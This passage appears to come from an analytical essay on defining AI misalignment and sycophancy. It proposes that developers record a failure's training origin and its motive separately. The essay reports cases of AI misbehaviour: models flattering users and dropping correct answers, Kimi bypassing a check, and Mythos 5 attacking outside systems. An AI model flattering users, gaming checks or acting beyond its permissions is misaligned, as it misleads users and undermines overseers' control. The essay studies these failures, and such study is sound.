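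| It registered that the user wanted criticism, but the habit prevailed | 25 |
| It registered this and praised the argument anyway to win approval | 15 |

All 100 replies are misaligned in DeepMind's sense, because even the first ten came from a habit that the developer wouldn't endorse. The count falls to 90 under the capability test, 40 under the "knew and proceeded" wording, and 15 under a test that requires a contrary motive. Four companies could therefore publish misalignment rates of 100%, 90%, 40% and 15% even if they agreed about what happened in every reply. A published rate is hard to interpret unless the company also says which definition it used.

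The word "sycophancy" causes a similar problem. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that it has historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a motive. They identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy in language models and observe that current research doesn't test whether people perceive the models' replies as sycophantic.

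*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that models should be called "complacent" rather than "sycophantic" because they have no interests, no concept of advantage and no social goals. The new word might stop readers from inferring a motive that nobody has shown, though "complacent" also describes a human attitude. But whether models have goals is partly a factual question. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise to be honest depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. That may or may not count as having a goal, depending partly on the definition, but it is a reason not to assume that every model lacks one.

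Disagreements about definitions can have practical effects. A company might promise to delay a release or notify a regulator if it finds misalignment. Under DeepMind's definition, a harmful habit of flattery could trigger that promise. Under the "knew and proceeded" wording, the company might first need a long investigation, which could be inconclusive.

### Recording origin and motive separately

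Developers could avoid some of this confusion by separately recording what they know about a failure's training origin and its motive, with the evidence for each, before deciding what to call it. Such a record might look like this for four real cases.

| Failure | Evidence about training origin | Evidence about motive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Suggestive: OpenAI suspected several changes, including a reward based on thumbs ratings, but published no experiment isolating one | OpenAI reported no test |
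| OLMo 3 abandoning correct answers | Strong: swapping the preference labels almost eliminated the behaviour | The researchers didn't test it |
| Kimi bypassing the check | Nobody has traced it | Moderate: Kimi did it less when there was less to fix, and investigators saw no cover-up |
| Mythos 5 attacking outside systems | Anthropic found no definitive cause | Moderate: the model read evidence in a biased way, but its awareness of this is unclear |

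None of the four has strong evidence in both columns. Researchers who change the training data usually measure how often a behaviour occurs, while those who investigate motives usually start with a finished model, often without access to its training. A single label such as "reward misspecification" or "deception" would hide how much evidence is missing from the other column.

Separate entries for training origin and motive also let a developer correct one without changing the other. Anthropic changed its account of why Mythos 5 acted as it did while the training origin remained unknown. A company with strong evidence about origin could improve its raters' instructions before finding out whether its assistant wants approval. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a heading for potential sources of misalignment, separate from its sections on monitoring training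 and on the model's capabilities. That document covers a model as a whole, but the same separation would be useful for individual failures.

Some evidence bears on both a failure's training origin and its motive, since what training rewarded can be evidence for one motive over another. Developers who record the same finding under both should not count it as two independent pieces of evidence.

Origin and motive alone do not determine every verdict. The capability test depends on what the model could do and recognize, and the verdict on the funeral joke depends on what the AI had been able to learn about the user. A useful record would therefore also include the model's relevant abilities and the information it had.

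Investigators may guess at a motive if the record has an entry for one. Anthropic's first account of the security incidents relied too much on the models' own statements, so a record should keep a model's explanation of its behaviour separate from experimental results. It should also allow "unknown". Singh and colleagues report that they can sometimes identify a motive when one simple factor is decisive, but that this is much harder in more complex settings, so many entries may stay unknown for a long time.
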